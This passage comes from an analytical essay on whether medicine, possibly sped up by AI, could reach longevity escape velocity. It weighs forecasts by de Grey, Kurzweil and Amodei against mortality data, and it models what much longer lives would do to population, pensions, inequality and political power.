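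Progress could come in steps. De Grey imagined a first generation of treatments that added 30% to healthy lifespan, which would give their users about 20 more years. If scientists developed a second generation within that time, the same people could use it, and so on. He sorted the damage that builds up in cells and tissues into seven kinds. He thought treatments should repair this damage rather than slow it, because repair can be repeated and slowed damage still builds up.

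He was less certain about dates. He said effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. He thought researchers had a good chance of tripling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years with about $100 million a year in funding. By 2014 nobody had done so, but the field had not received that much money.

### How fast death rates are falling

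Death rates in rich countries are falling much more slowly than 9% a year. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million inhabitants, from 1992 to 2019. They calculated how quickly the chance of dying within each of three age ranges was falling. In the 2010s, the yearly falls were:

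| Age range | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 54 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 55 to 74 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 75 to 84 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

To reach escape velocity, progress would have to be about three and a half times as fast for men aged 35 to 54 and about twelve times as fast for women aged 55 to 74.

In the Gompertz model, if death rates fall by a fraction ρ each year and rise with age at a rate β, the fall offsets ρ/β of a year of aging for each year a person lives. A fall of 1.4% a year offsets about two months, and a fall of 0.7% offsets about one. Escape velocity requires offsetting all twelve. These conversions are rough, partly because the chance of dying over a whole age range falls slightly more slowly than the yearly death rate.

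### Kurzweil's bridges

Kurzweil's route to escape velocity resembles de Grey's succession of treatments. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman described it in *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) as a series of bridges. People would use present-day medicine, diet and exercise to stay alive until biotechnology could change how their genes and cells work. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until nanorobots could repair their bodies from the inside.

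His date for the threshold has varied. It was about 2030 in his 2024 book and about 2032 in Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026), published in July. *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in November, gave it as 2029. He does not expect people to become immortal, since accidents, violence and infections would still kill them.

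Kurzweil still argues that medicine is becoming an information technology, and he now expects AI to speed up its progress by searching millions of molecules for promising drugs. But Gefen points out that most work on ageing itself is still limited to cell studies, animal experiments or early research in humans. For the 2032 date to hold, this work would have to become effective treatment in about six years.

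According to 24 Канал, Kurzweil says research already gives people back about four months for each year they live. In the Gompertz model, that would require death rates to fall by about 2.8% a year, twice the pace Bonnet and colleagues found at ages 75 to 84. Kurzweil may mean the gain available to diligent people who take up every useful treatment. Population averages cannot refute that claim, but he would need separate evidence about those people to support it. Even if he is right about the four months, the gain would have to triple within a few years to reach longevity escape velocity on his timeline.

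A model by Efimov and colleagues suggests why Kurzweil needs the nanorobots. It assumes that people's bodies could repair every kind of ageing damage except the mutations that build up in the DNA of ordinary cells. The liver would last thousands of years because it replaces its dead cells, but most neurons and heart muscle cells are not replaced. With several organs combined, the median lifespan would be somewhere between 146 and 194 years. The model's inputs are uncertain, and a way to replace brain cells would remove the main bottleneck. But the model implies that even if biotechnology could repair most ageing damage, lifespans would be limited to about twice today's unless it also solved the problem of mutations.

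### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. It would design experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out. Amodei asks what would happen in medicine in the five to ten years after such a system exists.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He concludes that many more talented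 researchers, human or artificial, could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. Researchers could pursue many of them at the same time because they do not depend on one another. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He notes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, useful data are scarce, and the body is so complicated that it is difficult to isolate the effect of a single change. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and the law restricts what scientists may do to patients.

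His argument about lifespan is mainly an extrapolation. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century of progress, compressed into a decade, might double it again to 150. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. He says people might reach escape velocity once they live to 150, though there is no guarantee that biology allows it. He concedes that he is relying on the long-run trend even though curing diseases and slowing ageing are different tasks.

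The twentieth-century trend in life expectancy is a poor guide to future gains because its main source, the fall in child deaths, has nearly run out. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, compared people born between 1900 and 1938 with people born between 1939 and 2000. In Switzerland, deaths before the age of 20 accounted for 70% of the slowdown in gains between the two groups. So few children now die in rich countries that saving all of them would add little to average life expectancy.

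Compressing a century of progress at the recent rate into a decade would not double lifespans. If death rates at every age fell by 1.5% a year for a century, they would end at 22% of their present level, and by Gompertz's law people would live about 17 or 18 years longer, taking life expectancy to around 100. Doubling lifespans would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing, which would be new.

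Compression would still make a great difference while it lasted. Fifty years of such progress in ten would lower death rates by about 7% a year, just short of escape velocity, and a hundred years in ten would lower them by about 14% a year, well beyond it. To stay beyond it, however, medicine would need another burst of progress every decade after that.

Amodei has repeated his forecast several times. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026) also traces the claim about doubling lifespan to a *60 Minutes* interview. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that he wrote in September 2026 that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. In a November video for prospective Anthropic shareholders, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

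He was more cautious after the company's stock-market debut that month. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports that he again spoke of a century of progress in a decade, but said "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time. Ramesh's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's own drug programmes have not reached human testing.

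*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Some evidence for similar doubts comes from Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms using a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a working drug. The evaluation is a useful check on what AI companies were selling to the drug industry, but it is weaker evidence about the AI in Amodei's essay, which would run whole research programmes instead of picking molecules for someone else's.

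### Olshansky's test

S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the prediction in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, published in *Nature Aging*. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries where people live very long lives, including Japan, Switzerland and Spain.

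Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that growth in life expectancy slowed in every population studied except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, whose people live longest, the researchers expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. In the United States, the figures were 3.1% and 1.3%. The averages across the populations studied were 5.1% for women and 1.8% for men, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a site that campaigns for longer life.

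Olshansky uses "radical life extension" in a less extreme sense than usual, to mean life expectancy rising by about three years per decade, as it did in the twentieth century. That is 30% of escape velocity. To show how demanding even that pace would be, his group calculated that in Japan it would mean about one in five women living past 120 and 6% reaching 150.

Other researchers have found a similar slowdown with different data. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that the average yearly gain in life expectancy across Europe fell from 0.23 years before 2011 to 0.15 afterwards. England's gain fell from 0.25 to 0.07, while Norway's rose slightly. In the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s but only 55 by 2018–2019, and women's yearly gain fell from about 72 days to 35.

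A slowdown in period life expectancy might reflect only a few bad years, so the cohort figures are important. Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000. In the leading countries, cohort life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each successive birth year before 1939. For the later group, the forecast gain was between 0.22 and 0.29 years, or 37% to 52% less. None of these cohorts is forecast to live to 100 on average. When the researchers assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast, most of the slowdown remained.

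Supporters of life extension reply that none of this is evidence about treatments for ageing. The newsletter writer peterottsjo, in *here we go again a longevity skeptic tries to predict the future*, objected that Olshansky's study lacks evidence for its title. The objection is partly fair, because death rates from 1990 to 2019 reflect the medicine of those years, when nobody had a proven treatment for ageing. But Olshansky and his colleagues made the same exception when they called radical life extension implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself. Their data are therefore strong evidence against the claim that existing medicine is already approaching escape velocity, but only weak evidence against the claim that AI will help invent such technologies.

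### Why curing diseases is not enough

Olshansky compares medicine to Whac-a-Mole, the fairground game in which players hit toy moles as they pop up. Each mole represents a disease, and the longer people live, the more moles appear and the faster they come.

Gompertz's law can be used to estimate how many years a cure would add to people's lives. If cancer caused a quarter of deaths at every age, curing it would cut death rates by a quarter. Because death rates rise by 9% with each year of age, people would then face the death rates that people about 3.3 years younger face now, and would live about 3.3 years longer. Removing half of all deaths at every age would add eight years, and removing 90% would add about 27. To add 70 years in this way, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by a factor of about 400.

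Even these estimates are somewhat generous, because they assume that someone cured of a disease becomes as healthy as everyone else. *The rise in the number of long-term survivors from different diseases* (Ebeling, Meyer and Modig, 2020) examines the growing number of people in Sweden with a past illness. These survivors have higher death rates than the general population, so as better survival increases their share of the population, it can slow the rise in average lifespan.

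If Amodei's list of cures came true and nothing else changed, people would live perhaps a few decades longer and would still die of old age. Slowing ageing would instead lower β, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age. If that risk rose by 4.4% with each year of age instead of 9%, the most common age at death would move from about 85 to about 154. Forecasts of lifespans of 150 or more therefore depend on a treatment for ageing, however many diseases AI helps to cure.

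A flatter death curve would not prove that such a treatment worked as hoped. Zhang and Gems (2026), in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, tested the usual assumption that β measures the speed of ageing, using small worms whose lives scientists can extend in several ways. When β fell, the longer-lived worms spent more time decrepit. Reductions in α were a better sign of extra healthy life. Humans may differ, but the result is a reason not to treat lifespan and healthspan as the same goal.

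### Vaupel and the broken limits

The demographer James Vaupel disputed claims that life expectancy has a limit. In 2002 he and Jim Oeppen showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, while experts repeatedly announced ceilings. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the ceiling at just under 65, unaware that women's life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed it.

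Bonnet and colleagues give two further reasons not to assume that progress is ending. In the 1960s, many experts thought that defeating infectious disease had used up most of the possible gains, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large new ones. In the European regions where people live longest, life expectancy also kept growing almost steadily to 2019, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown was mostly in regions that were already behind, which could gain a lot by catching up, without any new medicine.

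This history is a good reason to distrust any claimed final limit to life expectancy, but a much weaker reason to expect escape velocity. Vaupel's trend of three months a year is a quarter of the rate needed for escape velocity and slightly slower than the pace Olshansky considers implausible. If the trend continued for fifty years, record life expectancy would reach about 100, and people would still become frail and die much as they do now.

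Maximum lifespan may have no fixed limit. Blagosklonny pointed out that diet, drugs and genetic changes lengthen the maximum lifespan of animals by delaying the diseases of old age, and that nobody had yet used such methods on people. He also thought centenarians often die early because doctors treat them less thoroughly than younger patients. If so, the record lifespan of 122 years partly reflects inadequate medical care. But living to 150 would require much more than beating that record, and evidence from worms and mice may not apply to humans. De Grey himself expected treatments that imitate a restricted diet to add about the same number of years in humans as in shorter-lived animals, not the same percentage.

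### How long it takes to test a treatment for ageing

If AI designs a drug that slows ageing, researchers will still have to test whether it works, and a trial can only measure deaths as they happen.

A trial needs about 2,800 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in death rates. If 2% of participants die each year, that means following 28,000 people for five years. Larger effects are much easier to detect. A treatment that immediately lowered people's risk of dying to what it was ten years earlier would cut their death rate by more than half, and a trial with 1,000 participants could show this in about three years.

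This supports part of Amodei's answer. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so only huge studies can detect their benefit. Something that works very well can be approved quickly, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were in nine months. But infections during a pandemic happen within weeks, while ageing takes decades. A drug that halved the speed of ageing from the first day would prevent only about a tenth of deaths over the first five years, because the treated and untreated groups would start out equally old and their biological ages would diverge slowly. Such a drug could eventually double people's lifespans and still need a very large trial.

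A drug that repaired existing damage would show its effect sooner, which is another advantage of de Grey's approach. Researchers can also get results sooner by counting illnesses as well as deaths. TAME, an American trial of the diabetes drug metformin as a treatment for ageing, was designed to follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count new cases of heart disease, cancer, dementia and other conditions. A six-year trial that began in January 2027 would still end after Kurzweil's date of 2032.

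Amodei mainly proposes finding biomarkers of ageing, measurements of the body that show how fast a person is ageing. Scientists can already estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. If a drug's effect on such a marker reliably predicted its effect on lifespan, a trial might take only months. Amodei adds that the markers must stay reliable when researchers design drugs to improve them, since a drug could improve the measurement without helping the patient.

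In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths. A large trial then found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. For the same reason, researchers would have to check a marker of ageing at least once against what happens to people over many years before trusting it. Later drugs that worked in a similar way could then be tested much faster.

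A treatment could work long before anyone has proof. Amodei notes that people might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it. Many would probably take a promising treatment before the evidence was complete. But anyone who claims in 2032 that escape velocity has arrived will be forecasting future death rates, because nobody will have had time to observe them.

### What human trials have measured so far

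The best-documented test of an AI-designed drug is a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the drug. The company and its collaborators gave 71 patients in China either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

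The trial was designed mainly to count side effects, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo, which is encouraging for a disease in which patients normally get steadily worse. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain much of the difference, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. The trial is evidence that AI can help produce a drug good enough to test in people, but it provides almost no evidence about the speed of ageing.

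Cell reprogramming is more directly relevant to ageing. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes could return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers hope that a weaker dose of the same treatment will make old cells work like young ones without changing their type. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) cites experiments in which reprogramming lengthened the remaining lives of old animals.

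Early in 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Life Biosciences to test this idea in people. Its treatment, ER-100, uses three of Yamanaka's four genes and leaves out the fourth, which can promote cancer. Doctors inject it into the eyes of people with optic nerve damage, and the patients take an antibiotic that switches the genes on. The first trial is mainly about safety, but it also includes vision tests to look for early signs of benefit.

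The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can treat a small area and watch it closely. Treating the whole body would be far harder. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and co-authors doubt that scientists could reprogram cells throughout the body without serious side effects. Too little reprogramming would leave the cells old, and too much could make them lose their identity or form tumours. Success in the optic nerve would show that partial reprogramming can be safe in one human tissue, but researchers would still have to find a dose that suits the brain, heart and liver at the same time.

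## What much longer lives would do to population, pensions and power

Nobody has a treatment that would let people live to 150, but demographers and economists can work out many of the effects one would have by putting lower death rates into the models they already use for populations and pension funds. The effects on fairness, political power and boredom are harder to calculate, and philosophers have made the main contributions on those questions.

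### Why population depends mostly on births

The usual worry about ending ageing is that it would cause overcrowding. In 2010 the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova tested this with a projection for Sweden, which they chose because its records are unusually detailed. Sweden had about 9 million people in 2005. Women there have fewer than two children on average, and without life extension the projected population fell by a third over the next hundred years.

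In their main scenario, everyone stops ageing at 60. People's risk of dying then stays where it was at that age, as it would for someone who had just reached escape velocity. The median lifespan rises from 84 to 134 for men and from 88 to 180 for women. Other scenarios assume that some people refuse treatment, or that treatment also makes people younger. More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, lists the results:

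| Scenario | Change in Sweden's population, 2005 to 2105 |
|---|---|
| No life extension | −33% |
| 10% of people stop ageing at 60 | −28% |
| 10% at first, then another 1% each year until only 5% refuse | −13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| From age 40, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | +47% |

Growth of 22% in a century is about 0.2% a year. The simplest model of growth helps explain why this is so slow. It multiplies a population each year by 1 + b − d, where b is the birth rate and d the death rate. Gorvett (2014), in *Living to 100*, a paper for the Society of Actuaries, uses it to show that lower death rates need not make a population grow quickly. Even if nobody died, growth could not exceed b. According to More, Olshansky made the same point to the US President's Council on Bioethics in 2002. With no deaths and 15 births a year per thousand people,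 the American population would grow more slowly than it did in the baby boom after the Second World War. The model gives a doubling time of about 47 years at that birth rate and 70 years at ten births per thousand, somewhat shorter than Olshansky's figures of 53 and 80 years.

Even those rates would not last, because b counts births per head of the whole population and women over 50 rarely have children. As older people accumulate, b falls. The long-run growth rate r comes from an equation named after the statistician Alfred Lotka:

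∫ e^(−ra) l(a) m(a) da = 1

Here l(a) is the share of girls who survive to age a, and m(a) is the rate at which women of that age have daughters. After menopause m(a) is zero, so living longer after that doesn't change r. In rich countries nearly all girls already survive to 50, so better survival before that age could raise r only slightly.

Longer lives cause a one-time increase in population. If 100,000 people are born each year and all live to 85, the population is 8.5 million. If they live to 150, it rises to 15 million over the following decades and then stays there.

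*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (Bagalà, 2018) explains that if women have fewer than two children each, the population has an upper limit even if nobody ever dies. The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If each generation is 75% as large as the one before, all future births add up to three times the youngest generation. At 95% they add up to nineteen times, so the limit can be very high, and at 100% there is no limit.

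Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015), in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, used a large forecasting system to project what would happen if treatments almost eliminated death from disease within 20 years, starting in 2020. They also assumed that menopause would no longer end women's fertility. Extracts in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* give a world population of 14.8 billion in 2100, compared with 10.1 billion without the treatments. In the projection, the population is still growing in 2100, and reducing the share of people who go hungry might become nearly impossible.

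The figure of 14.8 billion assumes 1.9 children per woman, according to *What happens when we defeat aging*, a forum post about the study (Pomerleau, 2015). With one child per woman the population reaches 11.6 billion, and with three, 20 billion. De Grey, whose foundation sponsored the work, wrote that the growth "only rather modestly exceeds" the forecast without treatments. Pomerleau doubted this, with good reason, since 14.8 billion is 47% more than the forecast 10.1 billion, and De Grey's description fits the one-child case much better.

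Sweden is therefore a favourable example, and even there the projection was not a good forecast. By 2024 the country had more than 10.5 million people, mainly because of immigration. The projection is more useful as a model of a population with few births and little migration.

Over a few decades, preventing deaths can slow population loss more than raising births. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares the two approaches up to 2050. On current trends, Bulgaria's population will fall from 6.9 million in 2021 to about 5.5 million in 2050. It would be 6.3 million in 2050 if the country's death rates matched Japan's, but only 5.9 million if women immediately began having enough children to replace their generation. Lower death rates would also do more than higher birth rates in at least 28 countries and territories. A prevented death adds a person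 at once, while new babies take decades to have children of their own.

If crowding did become a problem, More thinks it would be wrong to respond by letting people die. He compares this to leaving a child's pneumonia untreated because she might recover and step on people's toes. In his 2018 book *New Methuselahs*, the philosopher John K. Davis proposes giving life-extending treatment only to people who agree to limit how many children they have. This limit would act on m(a), the part of Lotka's equation that determines growth. A government would also have to police births among people who might stay fertile for a century.

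### Retirement at 110

The cost of pensions depends on how many years people spend retired for each year they work. Suppose a population is stable, everyone works from 20 to 65, and everyone dies at 85. Each person works for 45 years and is retired for 20, so there are 20/45 = 0.44 retired people per worker. If everyone lives to 150 but still retires at 65, retirement lasts 85 years and there are 1.9 retired people per worker. To pay each retired person half the average wage, workers would have to give up 22% of their wages in the first case and 94% in the second.

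To keep the ratio at 0.44, the retirement age R must satisfy (150 − R)/(R − 20) = 20/45, which gives R = 110. People would work for 90 years and be retired for 40, both twice as long as before. Each extra year of life would mean about eight more months of work and four more of retirement.

If medicine were adding a year of life every year, the retirement age would have to rise by about eight months a year. A 60-year-old who expected to retire at 65 would have to wait until 76, and a 40-year-old until 121. France's move in 2023 to raise its retirement age from 62 to 64 set off months of strikes and protests.

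Real populations are not stable. The United States has 27.2 older dependents per hundred people of working age, according to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), well below the 44 in the example. This is partly because the American population has been growing and younger generations are larger. But the figure was only 17.9 in 2005, so the country already has to adjust even without a treatment for ageing.

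The most detailed estimates for American pensions assume a much smaller change than lifespans of 150. *Coping with Methuselah* (Aaron and Schwartz, 2003) summarises work for the Brookings Institution on what would happen if death rates fell by 2% a year instead of 0.6%. Children born in 2030 could then expect to live to 104, compared with 84 in the official forecast. Social Security, the public pension, would cost more than 25% of taxable earnings by 2080, up from just over 20% if death rates fell at the slower pace. Raising the age for a full pension by one month a year from 2018 would have removed most of the extra cost.

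Raising the retirement age by one month a year sounds like too little, but it is close to what the worked example gives. By Gompertz's law, the faster fall in death rates would add about two more months of life each year than the official forecast predicted. If people worked eight months for each extra year of life, the retirement age would have to rise by about 1.4 months a year.

The forecast for a world without ageing is much more drastic. Hughes and colleagues explored scenarios in which the average retirement age rises to 114 by 2100. Even so, savings would have to rise from 22% to 29%, and public pensions would grow from 6% of national income to about 14%. They thought this was close to the limit of what is feasible. None of these estimates includes the rapid growth that some forecasters expect from AI, which would make any pension easier to pay.

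Later retirement also requires people to stay fit enough to work, so people could not work until 110 if medicine mainly prolonged frailty. The IMF (2025) found that people aged 70 in 2022 did as well on cognitive tests as people aged 53 had in 2000. A decade of such improvement was associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the chance that someone over 50 was still in the labour force. Healthier people might work longer for other reasons, such as better education, so the link may not be entirely causal.

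Frailty also affects the cost of care. Aaron and Schwartz compare two assumptions about Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. If medical spending depends on years since birth, an 80-year-old's care costs the same however long 80-year-olds live. If it depends on years left until death, as the economist John Shoven thinks more plausible, longer lives mostly postpone the expensive years. Nobody can yet say which assumption is right, and with death rates falling by 2% a year, the choice between them changes the projected cost of Medicare in 2070 by about 5% of national income.

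The definition of "old" matters for the same reason. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* uses projections for Germany to 2050. In them, faster gains in life expectancy make the population age faster if "old" means over 65, but more slowly if it means having less than 15 years left to live. By the second definition, the share of old people in the stable population above would fall from 18% to 10% if lifespans rose from 85 to 150 years.

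Gorvett expects people to have several careers, with years of study or child-rearing between them, and to retire more gradually, rather than stretch out the present pattern of school, work and retirement. This could also change how people save, since someone who plans a break at 50 and a new career at 55 needs money long before old age. The biologist Leonard Hayflick warned in another essay for the Society of Actuaries that manipulating ageing was "fraught with unintended consequences".

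### What slower ageing would be worth

Pension forecasts include the costs of longer life but leave out most of its benefits. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimated those benefits from how much Americans would be willing to pay for them. Government agencies use this method to decide, for example, whether a pollution rule is worth its cost. Economists look at choices such as how much extra pay people demand for risky jobs, and infer how much people value a small reduction in their risk of death. The paper's model combined an average value of $11.5 million per adult life with assumptions about wages, leisure and declining health.

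A 60-year-old in the model would pay about $258,000 for an extra year of life if health declined with age as it does now, and about $537,000 for an extra year of good health with no change in lifespan. Slower ageing both lengthens life and improves health, and each added year makes better health more valuable because there is more time to enjoy it. The value of further years also falls more slowly with slower ageing. For a 40-year-old, the thirtieth extra year is then worth 57% as much as the first, compared with 37% if only lifespan increases.

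Scott and colleagues estimated that slowing aging enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion in total to people alive and those not yet born. Adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion, equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, or about a third of US output in 2019.

These sums are not income that a government could tax to fund pensions, because they include the value people place on free time and on being alive. They also vary greatly with the method. An earlier estimate valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for people over 51. Scott and colleagues' figure for a similar gain was still $21 trillion after they adjusted it to be comparable. Both estimates support the claim that slowing ageing would be worth a lot of money, but neither includes differences in income, which limit how much people can pay for a longer life, however much they want one.

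### Mortals and immortals

If life extension is expensive, the rich will get it first, and they may use the extra years to get richer. Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža (2008) built a simple mathematical model of this process in *Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth*.

Each person starts adult life with wealth m and marries someone with the same amount. Over a working lifetime, the couple multiply their money by a factor γ. Without life extension, they spend it on pensions, inheritances, and raising children at a cost of C each. They have as many children as they can while leaving each child at least as much as they had themselves.

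A treatment then becomes available that costs E per person and provides another full working life. Everyone who can afford it buys it, and each partner starts again with as much money as each of their children inherits. For a couple without children, wealth at the start of the next life is therefore:

m′ = γm − E

People can afford the treatment if m is at least E/γ, but they avoid getting poorer only if m is at least E/(γ − 1). With γ = 1.5 and E = 3, these thresholds are 2 and 6. The table shows two people, one on each side of the upper threshold.

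| Starting wealth | After 1 treatment | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

The person who starts with 5 can buy four extra lifetimes, with less money left after each, and then dies. The person who starts with 7 can keep buying treatment forever. In this example, the descendants of mortals never become immortal.

With faster growth, some of them can. Suppose γ is 2, a child costs 2 to raise and the treatment still costs 3, with no spending on pensions. The upper threshold is now 3. A couple who each start with just under 1.5 cannot afford treatment. Their joint wealth grows to almost 6, and they spend 2 of it on raising one child. As the only heir of two parents, the child inherits almost 4, which is above the threshold and enough to live for ever.

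Without pensions, mortals and immortals always stay separate if the growth factor per generation, γ, is below 1.618 (the golden ratio), which is 1.6% a year over a 30-year generation. Bogojević and colleagues used growth rates from 1960 to 2000 and assumed a treatment that costs 1.5 times as much as raising a child. They found that crossing between the groups was possible in Britain, the United States, France and several other countries, but many of these have grown more slowly since 2008. In one example, drug companies' most profitable price was also about 1.5 times the cost of raising a child. They took this as a sign that profit and social peace could be compatible, but a single set of numbers is weak support for that.

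Population usually levels off in the model because immortals spend so much on treatment that they have few children, or none if economic growth is slow, while the poorest mortals cannot afford children and die out. This result assumes that richer people have more children, which is often untrue. The model also has no taxes, no public health care and a fixed price for treatment. It is best read as an account of how a split could arise if governments did nothing and the price never fell.

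### Is unequal access a reason to hold back?

The price of life-extending treatment might fall a lot. Hughes and colleagues found that even the wealthiest countries could not afford to treat everyone at $10,000 per added year of healthy life, but could at $5,000. Poorer countries would struggle even if manufacturers cut the price there by up to 95%, as they had done for HIV drugs. Many people would probably go without treatment for at least some decades.

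The British philosopher John Harris thinks it would be unfair if only some people could get life-extending treatment, but that this would not justify withholding it from everybody. Hospitals perform kidney transplants even though there are too few kidneys for every patient, and nobody thinks they should stop until there are enough. Refusing treatment to people who could have it would not save anyone else. Life expectancy already differs by about 30 years between the longest-lived and shortest-lived countries, yet few people would want countries such as Japan to withhold medical care because of that gap.

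Davis reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what each side stands to lose. If a government bans the treatment, each person who could have bought it might lose 70 years of life. If the government allows it, people who cannot afford it still live as long as they would have anyway. They may find death harder to accept when others can avoid it, which Davis considers a real burden, but a much smaller one than losing so many years.

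The best objection to both arguments is that people without treatment would bear burdens besides distress. A kidney patient who recovers gains no lasting economic advantage over the patients still waiting, but someone who lives to 150 can keep investing. A million dollars that earns 3% a year after inflation grows to more than $12 million in 85 years, and the owner can use it to buy land, companies and political influence. Inheritance taxes would not apply until the owner died. The people without treatment would then be worse off in ways that Davis's comparison of life-years leaves out.

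This is a strong argument for taxing large fortunes during life and for subsidising treatment. It is a weaker argument for banning treatment, and a ban would also stop the price of treatment from falling. Some ethicists would limit subsidies to people who have not yet lived a normal lifespan. Aaron and Schwartz report that the law professor Alexander Capron rejects this limit because what people consider normal changes with what medicine can do. For example, few people in 1900 would have expected public insurance to pay for an 85-year-old's hip replacement.

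### Long-lived elites

Death regularly removes people from power. If judges, professors, company founders and dictators stayed healthy for another 70 years, younger people with different ideas might have to wait much longer to replace them. In *Youth Is a Strategic Resource. Can Medical Science Slow Aging?*, Constantin (2019) sees existing tensions between generations as a warning of conflicts that slower ageing could bring.

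Older workers who stay on do not necessarily shut out the young. Gorvett discusses the fear that they will, and cites research by the economist David Wise, who found no evidence that employing more older people had reduced employment among the young. An economy does not have a fixed number of jobs, since people who work also spend, which creates work for others.

But the number of top positions is often fixed. The US Supreme Court has nine judges, who can serve for life, and a new one has joined about every two years since 1789. If none retired and each had a constant 1% risk of dying each year, a seat would fall vacant about once every 11 years. Voters would also be older on average. In the stable population above, people under 40 make up a third of adults when everyone dies at 85, but a sixth when everyone dies at 150.

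Some evidence suggests that the deaths of leading scientists open up their fields to outsiders. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. But the study concerns scientists who died at the height of their influence, and does not show what they would have done with another fifty healthy years.

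In *If we solve aging*, the economist David Friedman suggests that people who did their best work young might have a second burst of creativity if they moved into an unrelated field. Some of the stubbornness of old age may also come from brain ageing, which a good treatment would prevent. But people with power have the least reason to start again at the bottom of a new profession.

Societies can replace their leaders without waiting for them to die, by holding elections and limiting how long anyone may hold a post. The US has limited presidents to two elected terms since 1951. Such limits are plainly better than the alternative Harris considered, in which a society decides how long people may live in order to make room for the next generation. Harris called this "generational cleansing".

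Term limits work only where leaders obey them. Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died, and a dictator who stayed healthy could rule for much longer. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and possibly living to 150. Legislators in democracies can solve the problem of entrenchment if they act before long-lived people make up most of the electorate. Dictatorships have no comparably good solution, though coups and revolts, as well as death, remove dictators.

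### Would endless life be boring?

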